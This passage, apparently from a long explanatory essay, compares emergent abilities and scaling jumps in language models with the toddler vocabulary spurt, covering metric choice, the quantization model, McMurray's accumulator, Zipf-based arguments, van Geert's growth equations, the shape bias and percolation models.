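They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, and found that at most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring methods showed any sign of a jump. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, two methods accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model rates the correct option as the most probable. The jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared when the researchers replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others).

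Finally, they produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. Small networks that compress and reconstruct pictures improved steadily as they grew. Counting only the pictures reconstructed to within a fixed error made this steady improvement look like a sudden new ability.

The arithmetic experiment is convincing, because the models' answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed. The BIG-Bench count is weaker, because it relies on a formula with its own cut-off. The formula divides the total rise in performance by the size of a typical step between models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence, even though most people would call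 the last step a jump. According to the survey, there are also tasks where changing the score doesn't remove the jump, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English.

The 2023 paper says only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that language models may still have real ones. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. Later experiments support the paper's more modest claim.

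### Jumps that remain on a continuous measure

The best-known counterexample comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested their checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. On eight of these, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and maths problems, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. For the two sets of exam questions, they also measured the probability of the right option and the Brier score, and both began to improve at about the same loss.

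The Brier score had already improved somewhat before that point, which could look like hidden progress. Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score does not always mean a better grasp of the task. For example, on questions with four options, a model that picks one at random and gives it a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75. Lower confidence alone halves the error, without the model learning any answers. Still, the curve shows a bend rather than a leap, with a flat stretch followed by a gradual climb.

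Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a sharper break. They trained small models from 200 seeds to add numbers and tested them on longer sums than those in training. At many sizes, the runs fell into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. To check whether strict scoring had created the two groups, they measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, which reflects the need to get every token right but has no cut-off. The two groups remained. In a similar experiment with multiple-choice questions, groups were sometimes visible in the loss but not in the accuracy.

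The Pythia models that suddenly learned to copy strings are another case, because the researchers measured the probability of the correct token directly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous statistics, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. Barez and colleagues conclude in their survey that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. They say it is still unclear which of the rest reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

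Even a continuous score can mislead when it averages over many questions. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted questions by difficulty in six datasets with apparent jumps. As models grew, they got worse at the hardest questions before getting better. On the easiest questions, they improved, got worse and then improved again. If these trends roughly cancel for a while, the average stays flat, then rises once models are improving on both groups.

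### Choosing the smoother measure afterwards

Stretching the vertical axis in the right places can straighten any rising curve. Finding a score on which progress looks smooth therefore means little unless there is an independent reason to use that score. There is a good reason to use the probability of the right token, because that is what training directly improves.

Edit distance is harder to defend as a measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 378, edit distance scores 376 and 978 the same because each has one wrong digit, although the first is off by 2 and the second by 600. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues more generally that researchers have to consider both a score's mathematical form and how the score relates to real mastery of the task.

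Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, raised a different problem in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. Li said the abilities are still unpredictable in the sense that the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to tell which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. This criticism seems too harsh for exact-match scores on long answers, where the formula predicts a steep rise. It is fair for multiple-choice scores, which don't depend on the length of the answer.

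*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes several checks before anyone calls an ability emergent. Researchers should use a continuous score where possible, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts and remove worked examples from them. They should also look for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump. If the jump still appears after these checks, it is much harder to attribute to the scoring.

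### When only full success counts

For some tasks the strict score is the one that matters. Jason Wei made this reply about arithmetic, where a nearly right answer is still wrong. It also applies to CSET's example of a model that can exploit critical software flaws. If all ten steps of an attack have to work, raising the reliability of each step from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the model's success rate from about 11% to about 60%, so the table above describes a real change in what the model can do. Similarly, a toddler who can pronounce most of "banana" but whom nobody understands can't use the word to ask for one.

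The strict score on a single attempt can also be the wrong one to use, for example when an attacker can check the result and try again. With an 11% chance on each attempt, ten independent attempts give a 68% chance of at least one success. The right score depends on how people will use the model, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences.

### Three meanings of "artifact"

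Someone who calls a jump an artifact may mean that the ability isn't real, that it grew gradually, or that researchers could have predicted it. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

According to Quanta Magazine, nobody disputes that large enough models can do tasks that smaller ones can't. Likewise, a two-year-old's ability to say 300 words is real whether she gained it gradually or suddenly.

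Growth is gradual in some cases but not in others. GPT-3's arithmetic improved gradually, while the Pythia models' copying did not. The rate criteria can't settle the matter for children, because a child would meet them either way. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across several sciences, notes that strict discontinuities in physics exist only in infinitely large systems. For any finite learner, abruptness is a matter of degree, and it is more useful to ask how much of the improvement happens within a given amount of training or experience.

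How steep a curve is doesn't determine how predictable it is. Scores on ten-token answers can rise steeply, but anyone who knows the per-token trend can calculate that a model will get most of these answers right once its per-token accuracy passes 93%. Vocabulary growth can be hard to predict even if every toddler speeds up smoothly, because some ordinary children reach 300 words nearly a year before others.

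Schaeffer, who led the 2023 paper, later found with Schoelkopf and colleagues that continuous scores don't solve this problem for language models. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) covers five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and measures how closely the score on each question followed training compute. On one science benchmark, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the right answer, but only about 40% did when it was the right answer's share of the probability among the available options. Switching to the Brier score did not help, and accuracy was worse still.

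To forecast which answer a model will choose, a researcher would also have to predict the probability it gives each wrong option. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4%, but raises the probability of a wrong option from 1% to 5%. It has improved by the first measure, yet it now chooses the wrong answer.

Jumps are also only one way a forecast can fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. Some of the other 28 showed a sudden breakthrough, but on others performance changed direction, varied erratically, followed no trend or fell as models improved. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that carefully chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it.

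## The view that many items of unequal difficulty are learned in parallel

Vocabulary growth can also speed up when the learner never changes and the researcher counts every word correctly. In *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion* (2007), Bob McMurray argued that acceleration is inevitable if children work on many words at once and only a few of those words are easy. They finish learning the harder words later, in large numbers.

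Many things can make a word hard to learn, including its rarity, sounds and grammar, the contexts in which it appears, and the child's own capabilities. McMurray's argument depends only on how many words there are at each level of difficulty, not on how much each of these factors matters.

### McMurray's simulation

McMurray gave each of 10,000 imaginary words a time to acquisition, the amount of experience a learner needs to learn it. These times followed a bell curve centred on 4,000 time steps. Each word gained one point per time step, and the learner acquired it once its points reached its time to acquisition. The model is a pure accumulator, meaning that each exposure adds the same amount of evidence at every age.

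The simulated vocabulary grew slowly, then quickly, and levelled off as the words ran out. The mathematics behind this is short. Let N be the number of words, F(t) the share of them with a time to acquisition of t or less, and f(t) the density of words at t (the height of the bell curve). Then:

- vocabulary at time t is V(t) = N × F(t)
- the rate of learning is N × f(t)
- the rate goes up wherever f(t) goes up

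Suppose the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1,000 steps.

| Time step | Words known | Rate (words per 100 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 228 | 54 |
| 3,000 | 1,587 | 242 |
| 4,000 | 5,000 | 399 |
| 5,000 | 8,413 | 242 |
| 6,000 | 9,772 | 54 |

The learner acquires 214 words between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and 3,413 between steps 3,000 and 4,000, although every unlearned word gains exactly one point at every step.

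This result depends on learning words in parallel. Someone who learned them one at a time, from easiest to hardest, would slow down, because each word would take longer than the one before.

McMurray also ran versions in which each learned word affected how hard the rest were to learn. Vocabulary accelerated whether learned words made the remaining ones easier or harder, so acceleration does not require help from earlier words. Mitchell and McMurray later examined this point in detail. McMurray concluded that acceleration is not evidence for a specialised process such as the naming insight. Such processes might still exist, and he suggested that some could be responses to the acceleration or could offset other processes that slow learning.

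Jennifer Ganger, whose study with Brent had tested individual children for a spurt, told Science News in *Calculating the Word Spurt* that other psychologists had already doubted that a spurt, if there was one, came from any significant cognitive change. McMurray then showed how little a model needs to produce acceleration. He expected any system that learns in parallel to accelerate too, including one that learns movements or concepts.

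### What the result needs

McMurray says acceleration is "guaranteed", but this holds only while f(t) is rising. If every level of difficulty had equally many words, vocabulary would grow at a constant rate. If easy words were the most numerous, growth would slow from the start.

This condition nearly restates the conclusion. If each word takes a fixed time to learn, the vocabulary curve is a running count of the words whose times have passed, so a suitable choice of times can reproduce any growth curve. We can test the explanation only with a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the ages at which children learn the words, because those ages determine the curve being explained.

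McMurray expects a bell curve mainly because of the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many independent quantities tends towards one. If sound, grammar, frequency and other factors each add something to a word's difficulty, the totals should be roughly bell-shaped. McMurray notes that the factors have to be reasonably independent. A more serious problem is that the theorem describes the middle of a distribution much better than its ends. If an adult knows 60,000 words, a two-year-old's 300 are the easiest 0.5%, at the end where the theorem is least reliable.

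The learning rate in McMurray's model also has an inflection point, at step 3,000 in the example, so finding one in children, as Ganger and Brent tried to do, would not by itself prove that the learner changed. However, the model reaches this point only after about 16% of its words have been learned, or roughly 9,500 out of 60,000. A single bell curve therefore couldn't explain an inflection point near 50 words in a toddler's learning rate.

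### Zipf's law and the case for linear growth

McMurray did test one independent measure of difficulty, word frequency. He made the difficulty of each of the 2,000 most frequent English words depend on the logarithm of its frequency, and learning in the model accelerated again. Learning was faster early on with frequencies from speech to children, and faster later with frequencies from speech to adults. In another version, every word had the same threshold, and each step gave one point to a single word, chosen at random with a probability based on its log frequency. Learning accelerated in that version too, and McMurray concluded that the statistics of word use alone could produce the effect.

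Mayor and Plunkett (2010), in *Vocabulary Spurt*, argue that they can't. Their case rests on Zipf's law, a regularity in which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The most common word occurs about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Suppose a child learns a word after hearing it a fixed number of times, the same for every word. A word that is half as common then takes twice as long to learn, so the time needed is proportional to 1/frequency.
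2. By Zipf's law, the frequency of the word of rank i is proportional to 1/i.
3. The time needed for the word of rank i is therefore proportional to i. The 200th word takes twice as long as the 100th, and the 300th three times as long, so words arrive at a constant rate.

Mayor and Plunkett estimate that an infant hears about 10,000 words a day. If these come from a lexicon of 40,000 words that follows Zipf's law, the child hears the most common word about 900 times a day and the 100th about nine times. A child who needed 1,000 hearings per word would learn the 100th word after about 112 days, the 200th after 223 and the 300th after 335. The child would therefore learn roughly nine words every ten days, with no slow start, which means that f(t) in McMurray's terms is flat.

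Mayor and Plunkett got the same result in simulations. When they drew words at random according to Zipf's law, vocabulary grew at a constant rate, and changing how many times a word had to be heard before it was learned changed only that rate. They then used real word frequencies from 27 collections of parents' speech, totaling 2.6 million words. This time growth slowed after about 100 words and then continued at a constant rate, which is even less like a spurt than steady growth throughout.

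### Why the logarithm matters

The two papers disagree mainly because McMurray used the logarithm of frequency and Mayor and Plunkett used frequency itself. Under Zipf's law, if difficulty depends linearly on the logarithm of frequency, the time needed to learn the word of rank i is a + b × ln(i), where a and b are constants. Vocabulary at time t is then e^((t − a)/b), which grows exponentially. The same words can therefore produce linear or exponential growth, depending on how the researcher converts frequency into difficulty.

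Mayor and Plunkett object that the logarithm has no psychological justification. If children learn a word when they hear it, the actual number of times they hear it should matter. The transformation can also give a word a negative probability of being drawn, because the logarithm is negative for any word that occurs less than once in the chosen unit of time.

McMurray could reply that repeated hearings bring diminishing returns. The 900th "the" of the day surely teaches a child less than the first, and this would narrow the gap between common and rare words. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how children learn, and if acceleration depends on it, the statistics of word use cannot explain the acceleration on their own.

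### Difficulty beyond frequency

The objection refutes the claim that word frequency alone explains the acceleration, but not McMurray's general argument, because frequency is a poor predictor of difficulty. If frequency alone determined difficulty, "the" and "you" would be among every child's first words. Frank notes that frequency accounts for only a modest part of the variation in how hard words are, and that meaning, grammar and sound also matter. Some combination of these factors could still leave children with few easy words and many harder ones.

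Mayor and Plunkett considered some of these other factors. They used word length as a rough stand-in for the difficulty of a word's sounds, and drew on a review of 13 studies of how quickly people name pictures. In all 13 studies, naming speed was related to the age at which people had learned the word, but word length had a significant effect in only three. This evidence is indirect, since how quickly someone names a picture may have little to do with how hard the word was to learn at 15 months. Mayor and Plunkett accept that context may matter too, and mention computer models that learn words from whole sentences and show something like a spurt.

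They also considered whether changes in memory between hearings could make the frequency explanation work, but neither stronger nor fading memories turn steady growth into acceleration. If memories grow stronger over time, children should learn common words even sooner, which removes the slow start. If memories fade, a child may forget a rare word before hearing it again and never learn it.

### A learner that gradually improves

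Mayor and Plunkett's own solution is to let the learner get better at learning words over time. In their final simulation, the chance of learning a word from a single hearing was (t/20,000)³, where t is the time since the simulation began, so doubling the time multiplied the chance by eight. Word frequencies still followed Zipf's law, but vocabulary now grew slowly at first and then quickly.

This shows that an improving learner is enough to produce acceleration. Mayor and Plunkett picked the cube to imitate what they believed happens in the second year, so their result doesn't show that children improve in this way. They say other non-linear increases would give the same kind of curve. They link the improvement to fast mapping, the ability to learn a word from very few exposures, and to changes in how the brain responds to new words.

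The cube rises smoothly, so the simulated learner never switches from one way of learning to another. Mayor and Plunkett believe a simple, general learning mechanism could produce the improvement. They disagree with McMurray about whether the learner improves, but their proposal requires no naming insight or other sudden event. Frank's later analysis of children's vocabulary records also supports a learner who improves with age rather than a pure accumulator.

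### The quantization model of neural networks

A theory of language models has much the same structure as McMurray's. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth fall in the loss is the sum of many small jumps. They assumed that:

- A model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they called quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a procedure such as addition, and a model either has it or doesn't.
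- Some skills reduce the loss more than others because more predictions depend on them. Training teaches the most useful ones first.
- The frequency with which text calls on each skill follows a power law. The skill of rank k is relevant to a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive number.

Call this share p_k. Suppose that the average loss on predictions that need a particular skill is b before the model learns it and a afterwards, with the same a and b for every skill. A model that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of

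L = a + (b − a) × (the sum of p_k over all skills after the nth).

For large n, the sum in brackets is approximately proportional to n^(−α), so the loss above the floor a falls as a power law in the number of skills learned. Each new skill lowers the loss in a jump, but it affects such a small share of predictions that the total loss seems to fall smoothly.

Michaud and colleagues then related n to model size and training length. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size. If the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p_k, n is proportional to S^(1/(α+1)) after S training steps. Across six Pythia models of increasing size, the loss followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.083. At that rate, doubling model size removes only about 6% of the loss above the floor.

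### Evidence for discrete skills

Michaud and colleagues first built 500 artificial tasks that met their assumptions. In each task, a small network had to determine whether an odd or even number of three particular bits, out of 100 random bits, were 1. Each task had its own three bits, and some tasks came up far more often than others. The loss on any one task stayed flat for a while and then dropped, generally earlier for the more common tasks. The average loss over all the tasks followed a smooth power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the separate skills and the power law into the data.

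The results on real text were less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. The loss fell at a single model size for some tokens, but at several sizes for most. They suggest that tokens whose loss fell at one size depend on one skill and that the others depend on many. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a sum of enough small jumps can approximate any gradual curve. They acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat the whole process as smooth. They also had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

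To look for the skills directly, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that pushed its parameters in similar directions. Many of the groups made sense, such as one where the model had to continue a sequence of numbers. The theory predicted that group sizes would fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was about −1.24, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but isn't a strict test of it.

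Researchers still use the model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extends it to skills that some network designs cannot represent, and argues that a more expressive design can learn more skills on the same budget. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies it to training that repeats a limited body of text, where more passes do not create new rare skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the usual version for treating skills as independent, since learning one skill may depend on having learned others.

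### Difficulty that depends on earlier skills

In September 2026, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, revised the theory to include such dependencies. In their version, the time a network needs to acquire a skill is proportional to

conditional complexity ÷ demand.

Demand is the share of examples that require the skill. Conditional complexity is how hard the skill is to acquire given the skills the network already has. Their example is computing the eighth power of a number, which may be hard to learn directly, but a network that can already square a number needs only to do so three times.

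One test of the theory used 64 tasks similar to those of Michaud and colleagues, each depending on two bits. The loss on each task dropped sharply, but at different times for different tasks. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as spread out as the drop on a typical task. More frequent tasks were generally learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning.

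In another experiment, each of 32 tasks combined a skill unique to it with one it shared with other tasks. The loss on one of these tasks fell when the network acquired the unique skill, levelled off, and fell again when the network acquired the shared skill. A single task can therefore improve in steps, even if every skill it needs appears abruptly.

The order of learning also depended on the data. Minniti and colleagues built tasks in which one computation could serve as a step towards another, and varied only how often each kind of task appeared. When the two kinds were about equally common, the network learned the simpler computation first and could build on it. When the more complex tasks were five times as common, the network learned most of them first, apparently by direct shortcuts. In this theory, a task's difficulty can therefore vary with the data, whereas in McMurray's simulation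 it was fixed.

Minniti and colleagues also suggest why skills might follow a power law. A few basic skills, such as identifying a noun phrase, are useful almost everywhere. They combine into a much larger number of specialised skills, each rarely needed. If the number of skills grows and the demand for each shrinks at suitably matched rates, a power law follows. In tests on artificial tasks, the exponents for model size came within 6% of the predicted values, and those for the amount of data within 27%.

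Minniti and colleagues' most realistic test used a small transformer trained on only 300 numbers to turn numerals into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They analysed its checkpoints and found 13 candidate skills. Three appeared almost at once, while the rest formed in separate periods, mostly between training steps 250 and 1,500. They then built a second model out of such units, and its top prediction matched the original's 84.7% of the time.

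The analysis required each unit to be either relevant or irrelevant to a given prediction, but it did not require units to appear suddenly. The step-like timing is therefore evidence for the theory, at least on this task. But naming numbers follows a small set of rules, and Minniti and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on ordinary text or large language models. They say it is unclear whether the theory covers complex skills that develop gradually.

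### An accelerating count and a smoothly falling loss

The theories for children and for networks share a basic picture but add up different quantities. A vocabulary count weights every word equally, so "gazelle" counts as much as "milk", while a network's loss weights each item by how often it comes up.

If all skills are equally hard and their frequencies follow the power law, the quantization model predicts that the number of skills learned grows more and more slowly rather than accelerating. With α at 0.4, as in the artificial tasks, ten times as much training gives only about five times as many skills. As α approaches zero, the frequencies approach Zipf's law and the count approaches Mayor and Plunkett's straight line.

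Unequal difficulty can change this. Suppose there are 10,000 items whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and that common items tend to be harder, as "the" is harder for a toddler than "ball". If an item that is four times as common needs twice as many exposures, the learner acquires it in half the time, and the number of items learned grows with the square of time.

| Share of total learning time | Items learned | Share of uses that involve unlearned items |
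|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 47% |
| 20% | 400 | 33% |
| 40% | 1,600 | 19% |
| 80% | 6,400 | 5% |

Each doubling of time quadruples the number of items learned, while the share of uses not yet covered falls by about 14 percentage points. The learner gains the same amount from each exposure throughout, but a count of items would show accelerating growth, and a frequency-weighted loss would show smooth progress that gradually slowed.

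The difference arises because many items are learned late, but each is rarely used. The last 3,600 items in this example account for only 5% of all uses. A model could gain thousands of specialised skills with little change in its loss, but its score on a test of only those skills would rise sharply.

How sharply a test score rises also depends on when the model learns the skills it requires. Michaud and colleagues expect gradual improvement on a test that draws on skills learned at many different times, and a sharp rise on one that needs a single skill or several learned at about the same time. They suggest that researchers could predict when a skill will appear by estimating how often it would help a model predict its training text. If Minniti and colleagues are right, frequency alone won't be enough, because how long a skill takes to learn also depends on which other skills the model has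 already learned.

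## The view that what is already learned speeds up further learning

In McMurray's basic simulation, knowing one word doesn't affect how fast the learner picks up the next. In real children it probably does. A child who knows "cup" and "spoon" has a better chance of working out "bowl" from a sentence that contains all three. If known words help with new ones, vocabulary grows faster as it gets larger. Psychologists call this effect "leverage". It can build up one word at a time, so unlike the naming insight, it doesn't depend on a special moment.

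### A growth equation with a ceiling

The mathematics of leverage resembles that of animal populations. More animals produce more offspring, so a population grows faster and faster until food or space runs short. Van Geert (1991), in *A Dynamic Systems Model of Cognitive and Language Growth*, applied the same equation to vocabulary:

next total = L + r × L × (1 − L/K)

Here L is the number of words the child knows now, r is the growth rate, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest number of words that the child's present resources, such as time, attention, memory and help from adults, can sustain. Van Geert compares K to the number of flies that can live in a sealed cage with a fixed daily supply of food, water and air. K can rise as the child develops.

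The term r × L makes growth speed up as L rises, and the term in brackets slows growth as L approaches K. Van Geert tested the equation on Dromi's diary of her daughter Keren. Growth of about 20% a week with no ceiling matched the diary until week 27, when Keren had 227 words. After that, her learning slowed. Van Geert calculates that to keep up that growth rate, she would have needed to learn 17 words a minute, day and night, by her sixteenth month of learning.

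The best fit treated the diary as two periods of growth, one that levelled off at about 25 words and another that went from there to about 350. For the second period, r was 0.35 a week. The first week therefore adds 0.35 × 25 × (1 − 25/350), or about 8 words. Repeating the calculation gives this run:

| Week | Words known | New words in the following week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 8 |
| 4 | 74 | 20 |
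| 8 | 175 | 31 |
| 12 | 285 | 18 |
| 16 | 335 | 5 |
| 20 | 347 | 1 |

The weekly gain almost quadruples in two months and then falls nearly to zero, even though the rule and its numbers never change. The gain climbs most steeply at around 75 to 95 words, so the learning rate has an inflection point, as it does in McMurray's model.

The close fit is weak evidence for leverage because it comes from one child, and van Geert chose the ceiling and the division into two periods after looking at the curve. McMurray's accumulator model can also produce an S-shaped curve like this one, even when learning one word doesn't make others easier to learn.

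### Skills that help or hinder each other

Van Geert also allowed skills to affect one another. For two skills with levels A and B, the equation for A gains one more term:

next A = A + r × A × (1 − A/K) + c × A × B

A positive c means that B helps A, and a negative c means that B holds A back, as when a child has two competing ways of solving the same problem. Both effects may occur between vocabulary and grammar. Learning grammar may require a minimum stock of words, but the two also compete for a child's time and effort. Keren's word learning slowed just as she began to combine words.

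In one of van Geert's simulations, two competing skills had the same settings, except that competition harmed one about 1% more. When both grew slowly, they rose together to the same level and stayed close for a while. Then the disadvantaged skill disappeared, and the other rose again to its maximum level. Someone who observed only the surviving skill would see a plateau followed by a second spurt, and might look for a cause at the moment the spurt began. When the growth rate was much higher, both skills survived.

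Van Geert modeled mutual support mostly by letting progress in a skill raise the ceiling on its growth. For example, parents may offer more demanding language as a child improves, which makes further improvement possible. In the simulation, if parents responded too weakly, the child's skill caught up with the ceiling and both got stuck far below the level they could have reached. If parents responded too strongly, their support swung erratically between too much and too little.

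Sudden growth can also start when one skill controls how fast another grows. The dependent skill barely grows while the controlling skill is low, then grows quickly as the controlling skill rises. The dependent skill seems to appear suddenly, even though every quantity in the simulation changes in small steps.

Van Geert suggests that a growth spurt may cause a reorganisation of the child's thinking, rather than result from it, because a rapidly expanding skill strains the old way of managing it. On this view, a child might start to sort objects exhaustively because she has learned many names. This fits the Korean evidence, in which children who heard fewer nouns began exhaustive sorting later.

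These equations can produce plateaus, dips, spurts and chaos, so they can fit many developmental curves. Van Geert acknowledges that they had not yet been properly tested. They also give little detail about how learning one word helps with learning another. Explaining that requires a specific mechanism.

### Learning what to look for in a name

One such mechanism is the shape bias, the expectation that objects with the same name have the same shape. A child who hears a red plastic cup called "cup" could take the word to mean red things, plastic things or things of that shape. With a shape bias, she can correctly apply the word to a blue china cup after a single example.

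Many of a toddler's first nouns each refer to objects that share a similar shape, so learning them could teach the child a shape bias, the tendency to assume that a new noun applies to objects of the same shape. This bias would then make later nouns easier to learn.

Smith, Jones and colleagues tested this in 2002 by teaching 17-month-old children four made-up names, such as "wif" and "dax", in weekly play sessions over seven weeks. Feinman and Lake (2018) describe the design in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*. Objects with the same name had exactly the same shape but differed sharply in colour and material. An adult named each object repeatedly while the child played with it.

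The researchers then gave the children two tests:

- In the first-order test, a child saw a familiar "wif" and three new objects. One matched the wif in shape, one in colour and one in texture, and the child had to pick the other wif.
- The second-order test was the same, except that the first object was also new and had a new name, such as "teema".

A child could pass the first test by learning what wifs look like. The second test requires a general rule about names, because the child has never seen a teema before. The trained children passed both, while a control group without the play sessions did not form the general rule. Smith and colleagues also reported that the trained children learned new object names faster outside the laboratory. This is some of the best evidence for leverage, because the researchers changed what the children knew and then saw them learn differently.

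Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith (2004) looked for the same connection in ordinary development. They saw eight children every three weeks, counted their nouns and tested them for the shape bias. Children whose shape choices increased more over the study also learned more count nouns (nouns that take a plural), with a correlation of 0.81. Within each child, the two gains from one session to the next were also correlated, at 0.75 on average. These correlations are strong, but they come from only eight children and don't show which change came first.

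The shape bias could also help explain why Goldfield and Reznick found that the words children added during their spurts were mostly nouns. The bias helps children learn names for objects, but not words like "more" or "bye-bye".

### The same bias in neural networks

Feinman and Lake ran a similar training programme on neural networks. In the simplest version, an object was a string of 60 bits, with 20 each for shape, colour and texture. A small network learned to name objects by shape, and the researchers varied how many names it learned and how many examples it saw of each.

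For the second-order test, Feinman and Lake gave the network a new object and three possible matches, then checked which match produced activity in the network's middle layer most similar to that of the new object. Untrained networks favoured shape 35% of the time, close to chance. After learning four names from three examples each, they chose shape 80% of the time. Feinman and Lake counted 70% or more as a substantial shape bias, so 12 training objects were enough to produce one.

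Another version used pictures of coloured, textured polygons, which made shape much harder to pick out. The image network needed about six examples of each of eight names to reach 75%, or 12 examples of each of four names to reach 70%. In both versions, networks needed less training data to pass the first-order test than the second-order test, as the theory for children predicts.

When the researchers named objects by colour instead, the networks developed a colour bias from fewer examples. The bias therefore came from how the names were organised, and the networks did not need a built-in preference for shape. Their speed is less impressive than the small number of examples suggests, because they went through the same examples hundreds of times.

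Feinman and Lake asked whether the shape bias and vocabulary grow together in networks as they do in children. They trained 20 image networks on 36 object names, 12 colour names and 12 texture names, roughly matching the proportions in early vocabularies. An object name counted as learned once the network named the object correctly at least 80% of the time on the training pictures. Networks whose shape choices rose more also learned more names, with a correlation of 0.76. The average correlation within a network was 0.53, weaker than in the children.

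This reproduces the pattern in children but doesn't show that the bias made the networks learn faster. Training on shape-based names changes the same connections that determine the network's choices in the shape test, so the two scores could rise together even if neither helped the other. A stronger test would be to give some networks the bias first and check whether they then learn new names faster than networks without it. Feinman and Lake propose such a test for large image-recognition models as future work.

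### When separate links join up

Leverage could also come from the way words connect. If you scatter thousands of buttons on a floor and tie random pairs together with thread, lifting a button at first brings up only a few others. Once the buttons average one thread end each, a large connected cluster begins to form. With a very large number of buttons, the biggest cluster contains a negligible share of them at an average of 0.9 thread ends each, about 18% at 1.1 and 58% at 1.5. Mathematicians call this process percolation.

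Stella, Beckage and colleagues (2017), in *Multiplex model of mental lexicon reveals explosive learning in humans*, looked for something similar in vocabulary. They linked 8,531 English words in four networks, each based on a different kind of link: words that people associate with each other, synonyms, words and their broader or narrower categories, and words that sound alike.

The researchers then looked for a cluster of words that stayed connected in all four networks. Every word in the cluster had to be reachable from every other through associations alone, and also through each of the other three types of link alone. They added words in the order people typically learn them, according to published ratings, with some random variation between simulated learners.

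In every such simulation, the cluster appeared suddenly after about 2,500 words, at a typical age of 7.7 years, give or take about seven months. A single new word joined at least 260 words together at once, and 420 on average. That word happened to link separate groups of words, but it was not unusually common or well connected.

Adding words in random order rarely produced a large jump, but the cluster also appeared suddenly when Stella and colleagues started with the most frequent words, the shortest, those with the most meanings, or those with the most links. These orders changed when the jump happened and how large it was. The suddenness therefore seems to come mainly from the structure of the network and the strict definition of the cluster.

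Whether growth looks sudden also depends on the measure. *Cognitive modelling with multilayer networks* (Stella, Citraro and colleagues, 2022) reports that the ordinary connected cluster, in which a path can mix all four types of link, grew smoothly over the same simulated years. Only the cluster whose words had to be connected within each of the four networks appeared suddenly. This resembles a score that gives credit only if every part of an answer is right, although a word's links may matter to the child however researchers count them.

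The cluster can't explain the toddler vocabulary spurt, which textbooks place six years earlier and at about 50 words. The 2022 review calls the cluster's sudden growth a spurt in language learning, but the simulation didn't test whether children then learned words faster. The links came from adult associations and dictionaries, so a seven-year-old's network may look quite different. The 2,500 words include only those in the data set, which leaves out most of the words an adult knows.

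Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues applied percolation to neural networks in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024). They trained transformers on an artificial language with its own grammar and rules about which properties could go with which objects. Once the models had learned this general structure, their performance on narrower tasks suddenly began to improve.

The researchers compared this to a network in which each link joins an object to a property. Connected links could help a learner judge combinations it has never seen, because similar objects tend to share properties. If the links are random, a large cluster starts to form when their number reaches about the square root of the number of possible pairs. With 100 objects and 400 properties, there are 40,000 possible pairs, so the cluster starts to form at about 200 links. Their percolation model predicted how the point of emergence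 would shift when they changed the structure of the data.

That prediction gives the neural-network theory an advantage over the vocabulary simulation. Lubana and colleagues could observe when a learner's performance changed and compare the timing with a formula, whereas Stella and colleagues inferred a jump from the order in which people learn words. But the artificial language was designed to have a clear structure, and ordinary text may not have a single such threshold.

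### Skills that wait their turn

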